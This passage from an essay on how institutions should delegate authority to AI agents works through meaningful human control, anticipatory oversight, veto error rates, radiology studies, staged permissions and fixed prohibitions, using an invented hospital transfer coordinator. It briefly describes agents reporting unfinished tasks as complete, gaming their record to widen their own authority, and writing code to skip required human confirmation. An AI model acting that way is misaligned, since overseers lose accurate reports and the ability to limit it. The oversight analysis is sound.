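This makes it hard to say whose control it is. Some ethical theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that any moral reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If a patient's recovery is equally a reason for the doctor, the vendor and the board, the coordinator's response to it does not show which of them is in control. Veluwenkamp writes that defenders of the theory of control could reject such ethical views, return to motivating reasons, or assign responsibility through tracing instead of tracking. He prefers the last option. It also makes the theory easier for an institution to use, because the institution can ask separately whether the coordinator responds to the right facts and whether anybody is in charge of it.

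Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the theory has neglected cases in which even the right reasons, once weighed against each other, do not favour one option. For example, a coordinator might have to choose between a hospital close to the patient's wife and one where the ward staff already know him. If neither consideration outweighs the other, the coordinator responds to the reasons whichever hospital it chooses, but something other than those reasons determines the choice. The authority can decide in advance who should make such choices, for instance by letting the coordinator choose when the stakes are low and the patient choose when they are high.

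### Why approval and review fall short

Theories of meaningful human control describe what a controlled system must be like, but not what the people in charge of an agent should do each week. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) address this gap in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of items an hour for the head of a research group, answering messages, scheduling meetings and declining requests. If the head had to approve each item, she would be doing much of the work she wanted to hand over.

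This argument depends on the number of actions. Duty managers could review 200 transfers a day. But if each transfer takes fifteen small steps, such as querying a ward or messaging an ambulance crew, the coordinator performs 3,000 actions a day. At thirty seconds each, reviewing them all would take 25 hours. Managers could therefore still approve the choice of hospital, but not every step leading up to it.

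She could instead review the secretary's work in bulk. Baum and colleagues object that some harms appear only as a pattern, which becomes visible after the damage. For example, the secretary could decline many meetings in a week, each for a good reason, but mostly turn away students who need supervision. Approving each refusal individually might not reveal this either, because no single refusal looks wrong. In the hospital example, a monthly report would show an average journey of about 36 minutes, which looks harmless but does not show the difference between patients with and without relatives.

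Baum and colleagues therefore want people to do more before the agent acts and to learn more from what it has done. They call this anticipatory oversight. It complements reactive oversight, in which a person intervenes in what the agent is doing, because the limits set in advance specify when the agent must call on a person.

The approach draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which describes how a person oversees an automated process instead of operating it. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine what to do, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Baum and colleagues regard monitoring as the weak point, because attention drifts and close monitoring defeats the purpose of automation. They emphasize planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards more than monitoring.

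Principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party gets a better-informed party to act for it, gives them three tools: a list of authorised actions, duties to report, and constraints that help reveal deviations. They reject the theory's assumption that the agent has interests which the principal can align through incentives. An AI agent may instead have picked up dispositions that differ from the principal's wishes, or it may drift away from those wishes.

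Baum and colleagues are also wary of treating the agent like an employee. The management writer Peter Drucker advised managers to set goals, leave people to work and assess the results, but this relies on employees learning the organisation's purposes through training and conversation. They argue that an AI agent has no such background and that talking to it may not change its behaviour. The first point has weakened, since current models can infer many unstated purposes and discuss them well. The second still matters, because a coordinator might explain perfectly why patients without relatives deserve equal treatment and still rank hospitals as before.

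### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues want the principal to write these purposes down in what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the rules, values and escalation conditions under which the agent works. It has four kinds of content, which could look like this for the transfer coordinator:

| Content | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Find a suitable bed; put clinical safety before speed |
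| Authorisation boundaries | Reserve beds for stable adults; never cancel an operation |
| Considerations | Patients without relatives should not travel further than others for the same care |
| Escalation triggers | Refer cases where considerations conflict; alert the medical director if average journeys for two patient groups differ by more than ten minutes |

The considerations, the main addition to the mandate described earlier, are distal reasons for the coordinator to weigh when the rules do not settle a case. They allow exceptions. For example, a hospital near the patient's home is normally better, but not if the daughter who will look after him lives beside a distant one. Since nobody can list every exception, Baum and colleagues want the agenda to preserve the reasons behind its rules.

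Many considerations come from the principal's role. A medical director, for example, has duties to patients before she writes anything down. Baum and colleagues use this fact to answer the difficulty Veluwenkamp raises about reasons that everyone has. Anyone may have a reason to care about fairness to patients, but it enters this agenda because the director's position obliges her to protect them.

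The agenda then goes through a repeating cycle:

1. *Specification.* The principal writes the agenda and can try it out in a simulation. The medical director might run last year's transfers through the coordinator before it touches a real bed.
2. *Runtime.* The agent acts within the agenda and hands cases over when an escalation condition applies. Training, restrictions built into the agent and outside safeguards all have to make the agenda effective.
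3. *Inspection.* The principal looks for patterns across many actions, with input from the people affected. She may find that the agenda missed something she cares about, or that it did not say which of two considerations should prevail.
4. *Revision.* What she has learned goes into the next specification, and the cycle starts again.

In the hospital example, the first agenda might not have covered patients without relatives. An inspection that compared groups of patients would reveal the gap, and the medical director would add the missing consideration and the ten-minute alert. The objection to bulk review still partly applies, because the first inspection also comes after 150 people have made long journeys. After that inspection, however, the coordinator's ranking should change and the alert should catch a recurrence within days. A simulation might have prevented the first month's harm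 as well, but only if somebody had thought to compare patients with and without relatives.

For the cycle to work, the software must be able to represent reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules, and incorporate revisions quickly and reliably. It must also keep records that a person can read across many cases. A million machine-readable explanations would fail this requirement if no human could read them, even if each one were correct.

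Baum and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight is compatible with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. For example, readable records help people monitor a system, and escalation conditions bring in a person who can override or stop it. Baum and colleagues leave open whether a deployer who writes an agenda might modify the system so substantially that the deployer takes on the legal duties of a provider. The health authority would want to settle that with its lawyers before rewriting a vendor's defaults.

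### Whether anyone can measure tracking

Tracking concerns what a system would do if things were different. Ordinary cases don't show this, but testers can create the differences. The health authority could run 100 past cases through a copy of the coordinator, add one consideration to the agenda and run them again. If the consideration matters in 50 of the cases, the coordinator's choices should change where it tips the balance and stay the same in the other 50. Testers need both groups because a coordinator that sent everyone to the nearest hospital would appear to take account of patients' frail spouses while ignoring everything except distance.

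Such tests can vary only the reasons that testers have thought of, so a purpose that nobody has put into words goes untested. The theory also sets no pass mark. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system need not be perfect and that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. The authority decides whether 45 correct responses out of 50 are enough for routine transfers.

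Several researchers have tried to break the theory into properties that people can check. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Meaningful human control* (2021), propose four. The comments on the transfer coordinator are additions:

- *The system has an explicit domain of morally sensitive situations in which it may operate.* An auditor could compare the coordinator's log with the list of patients and journeys it may handle.
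- *People and AI agents have compatible pictures of the situation.* If the coordinator counts every empty bed as free while the duty manager counts only beds with a nurse, this property is missing.
- *A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.* A duty manager who answers for transfers must be able to stop them.
- *Clear links connect the AI's actions to people who know that they are responsible.* Each reservation could carry the name of the person who approved the rule behind it.

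An auditor can check much of this from documents and logs, which makes the list more practical than the original theory. But a coordinator could have all the right names in its log and still discriminate against patients without relatives, so the list does not replace behavioural tests.

Research on driving has gone further towards measurement. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, divides tracking into four levels of reasons: moral, such as respecting regulations; strategic, such as going home; tactical, such as overtaking; and operational, such as steering. If a driver wants a smooth lane change, for instance, the car should make one the driver considers smooth. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) uses questionnaires and drivers' own accounts to examine how measured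 driving behaviour relates to drivers' experience of control. An institution needs both kinds of evidence, since a duty manager may feel in control of a ranking that never responds to her corrections.

Wood doubts that a system must track moral reasons to be under meaningful human control. He imagines a smart thermostat that learns to keep his office at a temperature he finds comfortable. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, although a visiting colleague has a medical condition and may become ill in the cold. The thermostat does not respond to the moral reason to protect the colleague, yet Wood considers it fully under his control and blames his own forgetfulness for the failure. He argues that people can have meaningful control over a system that nobody supervises while it runs, if they set its parameters, limit where they use it and tie each deployment to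 a human decision.

Wood's account suggests that the authority had control in the case of the patients without relatives and used it carelessly. On the tracking account, its control was incomplete because the coordinator did not respond to a reason that mattered. The authority would have to correct the agenda either way, but the two accounts lead to different checks. An auditor can easily verify Wood's parameters by reading them. They are enough for a thermostat, because its owner can foresee most of what it will do. A coordinator that chooses its own means can do harm in ways that its parameters do not cover, so the authority also needs the behavioural tests.

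### The illusion of control

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could produce an illusion of control. It generates agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions, which look like oversight whether or not anybody has influenced the agent. An institution could hold its inspections on schedule and satisfy its regulator without changing anything.

They say their framework makes this illusion easier to recognise but cannot prevent it. An agenda that gives reasons is visibly different from a compliance checklist, as is inspecting logs for patterns from merely filing them. The principal must also answer for harm within her role even if the paperwork is in order. The health authority could add its own tests, such as planting a known pattern of unfair transfers in a set of practice records to see whether the inspectors find it, and counting how often inspections lead to revisions.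 If twelve monthly inspections of a new coordinator lead to no changes in the agenda, someone should check whether the inspectors are reading the records.

Careful inspection takes time, and Baum and colleagues expect that a principal without enough support will fail even if the software is sound. The people affected also need a recognised right to object and the means to use it. Patients without relatives may have neither, although the coordinator sends them furthest away.

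Applying the approach to the health authority raises another problem, because Baum and colleagues write about a single person who supervises one or more agents. They say their account would need further work to cover an institution as principal, or several people who share oversight. The authority has a board, a medical director and twelve hospitals, and only the board can widen the coordinator's mandate. If the medical director inspects the records and finds that the coordinator needs access to information about patients' families, she cannot grant it herself. The cycle then has to wait for a board meeting, unless the board lets her revise considerations within bounds it has set.

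Baum and colleagues do not think current agents meet their demands. They cite a test of deployed agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete. They conclude that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and the software cannot yet support it, institutions should postpone deploying them. A health authority that accepts their argument could still use a coordinator to gather bed counts and draft transfers, but would not let it move patients by itself until tests showed that changes to the agenda reliably changed the coordinator's choices.

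## The view that authority should follow measured performance

A coordinator's authority can also be based on its test results. On this view, the health authority should compare the coordinator with the people who now do each task, hand over the tasks it does better, and take them back if its results get worse. The view also holds that serious decisions shouldn't be kept from the coordinator just because they are serious, since if it makes fewer mistakes, patients gain most from using it for those decisions.

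### When a veto adds errors

Letting a person overrule the coordinator can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose the coordinator proposes 1,000 patient transfers, of which 40 are wrong. A duty manager corrects 20 of those but also replaces 5% of the 960 sound proposals with worse ones, which adds 48 errors. The result is 68 wrong transfers instead of 40.

More generally, let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals that the manager corrects, and *f* the share of sound proposals that she spoils. Her veto helps only if

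e · c > (1 − e) · f

If 4% of the coordinator's proposals are wrong, a manager who catches half the errors must spoil fewer than about 2% of the sound proposals for her veto to do more good than harm. If the coordinator's error rate falls to 1%, that limit falls to about 0.5%. A veto that was useful in the coordinator's first year may therefore do harm in its third, even though the manager's judgment is as good as before.

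The legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes two well-known weaknesses in human decisions: bias, such as a doctor giving too much weight to a similar recent case, and noise, such as deciding differently before and after lunch (summarised in Conversable Economist, *the benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm*, 2025). *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) examines the tendency of many people to prefer a human decider even where algorithms do better. A hospital that keeps a human veto because it reassures everyone may make more bad transfers as a result.

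In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, the legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that critics hold software to the wrong standard. Government already runs on the "algorithms" of human judgment and committee procedure, which are arguably more complex and more open to abuse than software. Coglianese and Lai want officials to compare how well the two work case by case, and to automate only where doing so would demonstrably improve on present practice.

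Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that such comparisons overlook what people lose when a machine decides instead of a human, and that attention can drift from the moral parts of a decision towards the parts a machine handles. Error rates don't measure, for example, whether the elderly man who might be sent ninety kilometres from his wife had a chance to persuade somebody. The objection has force where the affected person has something to say, but it is a weak reason to stop a coordinator from holding an empty bed for an hour.

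### Delegation to algorithms in US law

An agency that wants to give an algorithm authority because it performs well also needs the legal power to do so. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may delegate some of it to an agency only with an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Coglianese and Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that Congress could authorise an agency to make rules by machine learning without breaching this requirement. Such an algorithm needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. Courts have accepted instructions as vague as acting in the "public interest", so they should accept a precise formula too.

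Courts have been stricter when Congress delegates to private companies. Coglianese and Lehr give three reasons why courts would probably not consider a machine even less suitable than a company. An algorithm has no interests to put before the public's, as long as authorised officials specify its objective. Officials also keep ultimate control, since they can reject a result, change the specification or switch the system off. And courts already let agencies rely on outside measurement. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, used a private company's audience figures in its rules on radio station ownership, and a court upheld this because the commission still decided what served the public interest.

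No court had directly addressed the question when Coglianese and Lehr wrote. It is a separate question of interpretation whether an agency head may hand a power to an algorithm under an ordinary statute, without explicit permission from Congress. Coglianese and Lehr also treat legality as only one test of whether an agency should automate. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) goes further and suggests that responsible automation might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than present practice does.

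Coglianese and Lehr's argument fits a ranking program with a numerical target better than a modern coordinator that works from written instructions. A court that accepts "the public interest" as a standard would probably accept the instruction "Find a suitable bed", but the system would still have to work out what "suitable" means. Such a coordinator is also harder to control. Coglianese and Lehr concede that officials may be unable to check a very fast system in real time and may have to correct it afterwards, which works for a bad rule but not for a transfer that has already harmed a patient.

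### The radiology experiment

Much of the evidence that a person and an AI can do worse together than apart comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither alongside the X-ray. Most diseases in the study have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

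The AI was given only the image, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to its own but did not improve their accuracy on average, because the predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was unsure. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average deviation from the expert standard by 4%.

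Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines the two judgments:

log O = b · log L + d · log O₀

O₀ is the odds of disease that the radiologist would give without the AI, L is the strength of the AI's evidence, and O is the odds the radiologist gives after seeing it. If the two judgments were independent, the correct weights on the AI's evidence (b) and the radiologist's own odds (d) would both be 1. The researchers estimate that b is 0.26 and d is 0.88, so radiologists give the AI too little weight.

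Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's output is eight times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. If the two judgments were independent, the correct estimate would be 67%, but the model of the radiologist's behavior predicts that she stops at about 34%. However, both judgments draw on the same X-ray. If the AI has only detected a shadow that she had already taken into account, its output adds nothing and the correct estimate is still 20%. She moves to 34% anyway because she treats the output as new evidence, so the advice makes her estimate less accurate.

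Agarwal and colleagues then calculate who should decide each case, weighing the cost of mistakes against $10 for a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. It is usually best to give the whole case to either the AI or a doctor. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since urged hospitals to adopt such a "division of labor", according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

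The experiment therefore counts against both a veto over every case and full automation. For the health authority, it suggests letting the coordinator settle the transfers it is sure about and giving the uncertain ones to a duty manager, who would decide before seeing the coordinator's ranking. But the calculation was done for one disease at a time, and managers might behave differently if they knew they received only the hard cases.

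These results, which Agarwal and colleagues first released in 2023, also come from an older AI, an image classifier from 2019. A current model could read the clinical history too, which would remove part of the doctors' advantage.

Later work broadly supports dividing the cases. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) re-analyses the assessments of 159 of the radiologists. When human time cost nothing, choosing the decider case by case scored 0.025 higher, on a diagnostic scale from 0 to 1, than using the best single arrangement for every case. As the cost of human time rose, the best policy became using the AI alone.

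*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined over 100,000 real scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. When radiologists diagnosed a clot against the AI's prediction, they and the AI agreed in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days that there was no clot. Some of those overrides were probably mistakes, though treatment may have dissolved other clots before the second scan. The figure also covers only patients who had a follow-up scan.

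### Which tasks suit delegation

An error rate alone does not tell the authority how good is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the delegator also look at the task, and four of the properties they list matter most here. Criticality is how much harm a failure would do. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result, and reversibility is how far they can undo it. Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference instead of fact. Applied to three of the transfer coordinator's possible tasks, with invented ratings, they give quite different answers:

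| Task | Criticality | Verifiability | Reversibility | Subjectivity | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a bed for an hour | Low | High | High | Low | Standing permission |
| Choose a hospital for a stable adult | Moderate | Partial | Low after departure | Some | Permission that depends on its record |
| Choose who gets the last intensive-care bed | Very high | Low | None | High | A person decides |

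When a result is too hard to check, Tomašev and colleagues want the delegator to split the task until someone can check the parts. The authority could separate "which hospitals offer dialysis and have a staffed bed?" from "which of these would be best for this patient?" Staff can verify the first answer with a phone call. The second still requires judgment that is no easier to verify, but splitting the task makes that judgment visible.

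Tomašev and colleagues also borrow three ideas from research on human organisations, including *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For AI, the authority would need to know how many agents or decisions a person can oversee before fatigue raises the error rate. Reviewing all 200 daily transfers at five minutes each would take more than 16 hours. If a good record on 150 of them justified checking only one in ten, reviewing those 15 and the 50 harder cases would take under five and a half hours.

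The *zone of indifference* is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Safety filters and system instructions largely determine this range for an AI agent. Suppose the coordinator asks an ambulance-scheduling agent for the first available vehicle, and that agent passes the request to a third agent, which sends a vehicle without oxygen. Each request was permissible, but the patient needed oxygen. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when an allowed request is ambiguous enough to question. Whoever measures the agents' performance would therefore have to measure complete transfers, because each agent could have an excellent record on its own step even when transfers fail.

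*Trust calibration* means matching trust to actual ability. It is hard because AI models can be confident when they are wrong, and because people quickly withdraw trust after an unexpected error. One widely reported bad transfer might lead the board to suspend a coordinator that makes half as many mistakes as its staff, while regular small errors go unnoticed.

The paper offers a framework and reasons for setting authority this way, but it reports no experiment and no evidence that institutions which do so make fewer mistakes.

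### Earning authority task by task

A coordinator that does one task well may fail at a closely related one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone on tasks from the company's own researchers succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring the training of AI models, 35% when launching it, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. An agent that has earned the authority to monitor training runs has therefore not yet earned the authority to launch them. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models.

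Averages across tasks can also rise without any gain in ability. At OpenAI's rates, an agent that splits its tasks equally between monitoring and writing such code would succeed 52% of the time. If its users learned to give it nine monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average would rise to about 74%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's overall success rate for tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and that the company warned that changes in what researchers chose to delegate may explain part of the increase.

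Even the 79% would be far too low for hospital transfers, and demanding more reliability can sharply reduce the range of suitable tasks. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that benchmarks favour tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. A vendor's benchmark score is therefore a reason to try the coordinator, but its authority should be widened only on the basis of results from the twelve hospitals.

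### What a good average leaves out

Rare cases barely affect an average. At 200 transfers a day, the coordinator handles 73,000 a year. If one patient in 10,000 has a condition that makes the usual choice of hospital dangerous, about seven patients a year will have it. The coordinator could get all seven wrong and its overall success rate would fall by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Seven cases are also too few to give a reliable failure rate when counted separately. Even if all seven went well, the true failure rate could be up to about 35%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

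A coordinator's record may also not predict how it will perform under different conditions. A coordinator that did well in an ordinary winter may do badly when a power cut closes two emergency departments. A vendor can also replace the underlying model overnight, and the new version may be better on average but fail at something the old one did reliably. A high success rate does not show that the coordinator stayed within its limits, which requires separate evidence.

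Comparing the coordinator with people can also mislead. The authority sees what happened to a patient at the hospital the coordinator chose, but not what would have happened elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues mention a related difficulty in medical data, where doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. If duty managers receive the sickest patients, their results will look worse than the coordinator's even if their judgment is better. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can also improve its record by taking only easy, low-risk work, which a coordinator could do if it were free to escalate any case.

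Some decisions have no agreed right answer to measure against. In the radiology experiment, five experts could set the standard because they were judging whether a disease was present, but no panel can establish in the same way how many extra minutes of travel a wife's daily visits are worth. The authority could score the coordinator on journey times, readmissions or complaints, and each choice would make a different coordinator look best.

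Research raises a milder version of the problem. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents spent six days on the questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents' logs did show real failures, such as abandoning promising directions because of poor data. But the reviewers knew they were judging AI-written papers and may have preferred their own approach, so even their unanimous verdict was partly a matter of judgment.

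### Staged authority and re-testing

Defenders of this view can accept most of these objections and still answer that authority need not arrive all at once. Tomašev and colleagues call this graduated authority. An agent without a record works under mandatory oversight and strict caps, and one with a strong record works with little intervention. For each type of transfer, the health authority could use four stages:

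1. The coordinator makes proposals that nobody acts on, and the authority compares them with what the duty managers decide.
2. Its proposals go to a manager, who approves or changes each one.
3. It acts alone on up to twenty transfers a day, and managers check a random sample.
4. The daily cap goes, but the random checks continue. The permission lapses after six months, or sooner if the vendor changes the model.

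How long it takes to show that an AI coordinator is reliable depends on how often a given kind of case occurs. Showing with 95% confidence that serious errors affect fewer than 1% of cases requires about 300 consecutive cases without one. At 150 routine transfers a day, that takes two days, plus however long harm takes to become apparent. For a condition that occurs seven times a year, it takes about 43 years. Experience alone therefore cannot justify giving the coordinator authority over rare cases, and people should keep handling them unless there is other evidence that it is reliable.

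Simulation might supply some of that evidence. Coglianese and Lehr cite a model for moving infectious patients around a hospital, which works because the people, rooms and routes of infection are reasonably well known. They doubt that regulators understand more complex systems, such as financial markets, well enough to produce realistic data. Likewise, the authority could plausibly simulate a bed shortage to test the coordinator, but it would know much less about how twelve hospitals behave during a cyberattack.

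Staging helps least where people disagree about the right answer. Someone must first choose a standard, for example by deciding that family visits justify up to twenty extra minutes in an ambulance. Evaluators can then measure whether the coordinator applies that standard, but not whether the standard is a good one.

The board also has to decide who moves the coordinator from one stage to the next. Tomašev and colleagues would tie permissions to continuously updated measures of trust, with "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's access as soon as its score drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious. Automatic cuts are sensible because the worst result is usually some extra work for people. Automatic promotion is riskier because, if the coordinator can influence its score by escalating difficult cases, it can in effect widen its own authority, and the mandate begins to resemble an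 autonomous one. The board can avoid this by approving the stages in advance and requiring a named person to sign each promotion.

Taking back control of transfers works only if the hospitals still have people who can arrange them. The authority could keep giving managers one in twenty routine transfers, selected at random. That would preserve some skill and provide a fair comparison, since managers and the coordinator would receive similar patients. But if the coordinator is better, the patients assigned to managers get the weaker decision-maker. Seven or eight practice cases a day would also not provide enough staff to take on 200 transfers on the morning a circuit breaker trips.

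## The view that some authority must never be delegated

Under staged authority, a coordinator with a good enough record could eventually receive any power that the health authority holds. Defenders of fixed prohibitions want some powers withheld however good the record is. They can accept that the coordinator arranges transfers better than the duty managers do, because their argument does not depend on the coordinator making mistakes.

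### Three separate claims

The view combines three claims, each with its own reasons:

- *No AI should hold an autonomous mandate.* If the AI could widen its own authority, or nobody could revoke it, the institution might be unable to correct a mistake.
- *Certain decisions need a human author.* The usual examples are killing, punishing and making law.
- *Nobody should hold power that the people subject to it cannot check.* This applies to ministers and companies as much as to AI.

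A person can accept one of these and reject the others. A missile that picks its own targets under orders that officers can revoke at any moment has no autonomous mandate, but no person chose whom it kills. If a hospital director told an obedient coordinator to send her critics' relatives to distant wards, a human would have made that decision, but her power would be unchecked if nobody could appeal her decisions or remove her.

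On this view, humans must make certain decisions because those decisions involve more than reaching the right outcome. A prison sentence expresses a community's condemnation as well as locking somebody up. If software imposed the sentence, even exactly the one a good judge would have chosen, nobody would have judged the prisoner. Legislators live under the laws they pass, and voters can remove them. A soldier who fires could have refused. If these reasons are right, a lower error rate would not justify delegating such decisions to software.

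This list is much shorter than "every consequential decision". Few of the 200 daily transfers would be on it, although the choice of who gets the last intensive-care bed might be. The view also allows AI to assist with decisions on the list. A legislator who votes for an AI-drafted bill is still one of its authors if she understands it and is free to amend or reject it.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

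*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by how much of a program's flow the AI model controls. The transfer examples here are not from the paper.

| Level | What the model controls | Possible task for the transfer coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's course | Summarise a patient's notes |
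| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sort requests into urgent and routine |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | Query the bed database for a ward it selects |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and when to stop | Compare hospitals, reserve a bed and request an ambulance |
| Fully autonomous agent | The whole course, because it writes and runs new code | Write a program for a task nobody foresaw |

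The researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed what vendors, surveys and news reports said about agents. They listed fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and considered how greater autonomy affects each. They found that it increases both benefits and risks for some values, including efficiency, and increases the risks for safety, privacy and security. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security breaches its developers did not foresee, and may get around a safeguard.

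Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit to weigh against these risks, whereas semi-autonomous systems can be useful while leaving people some control. They acknowledge an opposing view that fully autonomous systems could compensate for human error and irrationality, but reply that even an AI with general human-level ability should remain under some human control.

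The paper identifies kinds of risk but does not measure how likely they are. It also defines full autonomy inconsistently. Its table of levels includes any model that creates and runs new code, while its introduction adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". The difference matters because coding agents now routinely write and run programs. A coordinator gains no authority by writing a short program in a sealed environment to calculate driving times, but the prohibition should cover a coordinator that widens its own mandate by writing a program to skip a doctor's confirmation.

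The paper also describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. These computers were not AI agents, so the incident is weak evidence about agents in general. It is better evidence for having people check a second, independent source before an irreversible act. For a hospital transfer, the check might be a phone call to the receiving ward.

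### When the overseers understand less than the system

An AI could have strict legal limits and still be too capable for anyone to check. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) imagines a public body that gives a limited role to an AI far more capable than any human institution. Rost assumes favourable conditions, in which the AI tries to fulfil its mandate, people can legally override it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. Rost then applies six tests, trying each first on an existing institution.

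| Test | Question | Existing case | Result for the imagined AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Fails, and solving this needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone impose consequences? | Central banks | Weak, though technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators and emergency powers | Unsolved, though technical progress might help |
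| Non-domination | Can people contest its power, even if it uses that power well? | European Commission | Fails, and solving this needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower bodies cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU bills | Fails, though better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can everyone else cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, though better institutions might help |

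Central banks show how a legislature can control experts who know more than it does. A bank publishes minutes, its officials testify, and politicians can eventually replace its leaders. These checks are largely independent, so a bank that explains itself badly may still face hard questions and lose its governor. But they all rely on legislators and their economists being able to judge the bank's work, for instance by looking at inflation. If nobody could judge an AI coordinator's work, the same checks on it would all fail at once.

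Courts illustrate a similar limit. A diligent reader can work through even a difficult 200-page judgment because the judge reasons in much the same way as the reader. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, but required warnings about its limitations and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence. The developer withheld the program's workings as a trade secret, a problem that disclosure could have solved. Rost distinguishes such secrecy from incomprehensibility, where people could see every step of the reasoning and still not follow it.

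A superhuman AI could dominate people even if it treated everyone well. Rost takes this concept of domination from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it.

Subsidiarity is the test most relevant to the health authority, because Rost describes three ways a limited role grows. If the coordinator does well, the board might add ambulance dispatch, then staff rotas. During a flood, the coordinator might act outside its mandate, and the board might approve this afterwards because it worked. The boundaries are also unclear, since finding a bed for one patient easily becomes deciding which other patient should give one up. Each extension could be sensible and properly authorised. A fixed prohibition can stop the series before it reaches a point nobody would have approved at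 the start.

An obvious objection is that an AI defined as beyond human understanding was bound to fail the tests, because they come from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand and contest power. Rost replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, and that the exercise exposes an assumption political theorists had never needed to state. The varied results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superhuman AI could ever pass. The analysis also considers only a single AI, though several systems that check one another might do better on some tests.

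Today's transfer coordinator is not in this position, because doctors can examine a proposed transfer and see what is wrong with it. But the health authority would move towards this position if the hospitals lost everyone who could tell a good ranking from a bad one.

### Lethal force in US policy and UN talks

The debate that produced the idea of meaningful human control has led to only limited rules on weapons. In the United States, the main one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, although people often think it does.

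The directive also requires realistic testing, operator training and compliance with the law of war. Senior officials must approve most new weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, once before formal development and again before fielding. Some supervised defensive systems, such as those that intercept sudden or massed attacks on a crewed ship, are exempt from this review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it for urgent military need. The directive therefore sets an approval procedure rather than a ban, and the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

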